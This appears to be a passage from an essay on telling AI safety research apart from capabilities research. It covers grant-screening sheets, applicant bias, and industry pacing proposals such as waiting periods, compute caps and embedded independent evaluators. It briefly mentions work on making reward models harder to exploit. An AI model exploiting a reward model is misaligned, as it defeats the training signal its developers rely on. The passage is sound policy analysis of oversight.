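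That may be true where a few projects produce most of the breakthroughs. Even so, the funder could get most of the benefit with less harm by treating a flag as a reason for a second look. It could fund the work on condition that the researchers measure general capabilities as well as safety and discuss the results with someone outside the project before publishing. Nineteen teams would then lose some time instead of their grants, and the people making the final decision would have results to consider.

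### Errors, bias and discouragement

Screening can also miss a project. The induction-heads researchers could have truthfully given reassuring answers to most of the sheet's questions, yet other people soon used their finding to design H3. Missing it turned out not to do serious harm, but no reviewer could have known that in advance.

The past may also be a poor guide to which fields need watching. A commenter on Soares's essay doubted that interpretability would help capabilities researchers, because they had mostly made progress by tinkering with designs and keeping whatever worked. Others pointed out that tinkering gets expensive as models grow, which could lead researchers to look for insights elsewhere, including in interpretability. Safety research that was harmless when experiments were cheap could then become useful to companies, even if the research itself hadn't changed.

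Applicants have an obvious reason to judge their own work kindly. Question 10 helps a little, since an applicant who can't think of any way the work might do harm probably hasn't tried. But if a funder penalises candid answers, applicants will soon stop giving them. Daniels-Koch and Freedman's sheet is more worrying than the one for adversarial training mainly because they were more forthcoming. A fairer system would have somebody else answer the question, ideally someone who knows how companies train models. The funder would have to choose someone discreet, because that person would learn about the idea.

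A funder whose only rule is to forbid side effects would approve projects that are harmless but useless. The sheet's first eight questions guard against this as long as reviewers give them real weight.

Screening could discourage good researchers, including beginners. Newcomers to interpretability sometimes hesitate to start a project because it might be dangerous, and more experienced researchers tell them not to worry, since an unsupervised first project is very unlikely to advance capabilities. A long risk form could make them more hesitant for almost no benefit. It would be more sensible to require the form only from experienced teams working in directions known to advance capabilities as well as alignment.

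The other worry is who remains in a field when cautious people leave. One commenter on Soares's essay argued that if researchers who take the dangers seriously hold back their work, the most advanced systems will come from people who expect no trouble and like to share everything. The strength of this argument depends on how much the cautious researchers would have changed by staying. Their departure is a loss if they would have worked on safety inside the teams building those systems, but if they would only have made the systems more capable, it is hard to see why their caution would have helped.

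Hendrycks and Mazeika's case for avoiding side effects is more moderate than the word "screening" may suggest. They expect humanity to need greater capabilities eventually, and want safety researchers to aim for safety gains that ordinary progress would not have brought. They compare safety researchers to information security engineers, who cooperate with other software engineers but aren't expected to make the program faster.

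They also considered the objection that safety work could create false confidence and lead companies to deploy systems earlier. They replied that many companies had no credible safety effort at all, so false confidence was mostly a future danger. That reply was reasonable in 2022 but is weaker now that the leading companies have large safety teams and base release decisions partly on those teams' reports. Screeners should therefore also consider whether a result would persuade a company to release a system sooner, and whether it would improve safety enough to justify the earlier release.

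A more basic objection is that the safety of any technique depends on who receives it. A model that reliably does what its user wants will help a careless user build a dangerous AI system, and a model that answers truthfully will give that user accurate advice. A better tool for inspecting networks could help a government evaluator find a hidden fault or help a company get ahead of its competitors. On this view, researchers who want to do good cannot rely on a list of approved topics and have to think about the people and institutions around them.

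This objection weakens the case for checklists more than the case for screening in general. A funder could add a question about who the first three users are likely to be and what each would do with the result. The answer might affect the form of the grant more than the decision to make it. For example, a funder could pay for a tool that finds dangerous abilities in models and give it to independent evaluators a year before anyone else. Some people who stress this objection also accept the overhang argument that faster progress is not always worse. If they are right, even a reliable forecast of synergy wouldn't be enough for a funder to decide whether to refuse a grant.

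### Pacing plans need the same distinction

In 2026, the problem of telling safety research from capabilities research spread from individual grants to proposals for the whole industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must improve capabilities more slowly so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". This assumes that someone can tell capabilities work from risk prevention and slow the first without slowing the second.

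The August report by IFP contains a more detailed plan. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff to other work. It could spread existing AI more widely, through new applications and more computing power for customers, or do research that makes further automation safer. This research could improve the models themselves or make society more resilient, for instance to cyberattacks.

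IFP leaves open which activities to restrict, but suggests the limits might depend on the speed of the research or the capabilities it aims at. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to write guidelines. The guidelines will also have to define where the resources may go. Suppose a company that spends all its research effort on capabilities moves a fifth of it to safety. If that safety work advances capabilities a tenth as much as direct work would, the effective capabilities effort falls by 18%. If it advances them half as much, the effort falls by only 10%. If it advances them equally, the effort doesn't fall at all, even though the company has complied with the rule.

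Companies would also have a reason to pick the safety projects that most helped their products. A firm that moved its staff to making reward models harder to exploit would satisfy the rule and could then train for longer, while a more scrupulous rival that worked on societal resilience would fall behind. IFP says a pacing policy should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies, but a loose definition of safety research would do so. Research on resilience is easier to classify than research on the models, so a regulator might reasonably give it more credit.

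The waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed for new models faces the same difficulty. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He assumes the rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, and he stresses that the estimates are very uncertain. Anthropic's 14-day version would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the company kept to it throughout.

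By the same modelling, Anthropic's six-week delay in pre-training its next model postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. If he is roughly right, restricting what models may work on matters more than delaying a training run, and the benefit of a waiting period depends heavily on how companies classify the work.

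A rule based on purpose would let a company use a new model for anything it sincerely regarded as safety research, including building better reward models. A rule based on effects would exclude much of scalable oversight, and perhaps interpretability. As a compromise, safety teams could use the new model immediately but keep their results out of the training of other models until the waiting period ended. Nobody would then have to predict a project's side effects. However, useful safety fixes would also reach the next model late, so regulators would need a way to grant exceptions.

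Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap on all research would avoid sorting projects, but safety teams would compete with capabilities teams for the limited supply. Exempting safety research would protect safety teams but require someone to decide which projects qualify.

Whichever rule governments choose, someone outside the company will have to check how it is applied. Job titles won't be much help, because the agents that Anthropic's researchers set to work on alignment failures could do capabilities research if given different benchmarks. Amodei and Lifland both support placing independent evaluators inside AI companies with roughly the access of an employee. These evaluators could track whether a project's results were used in a safety test or to train the next model.
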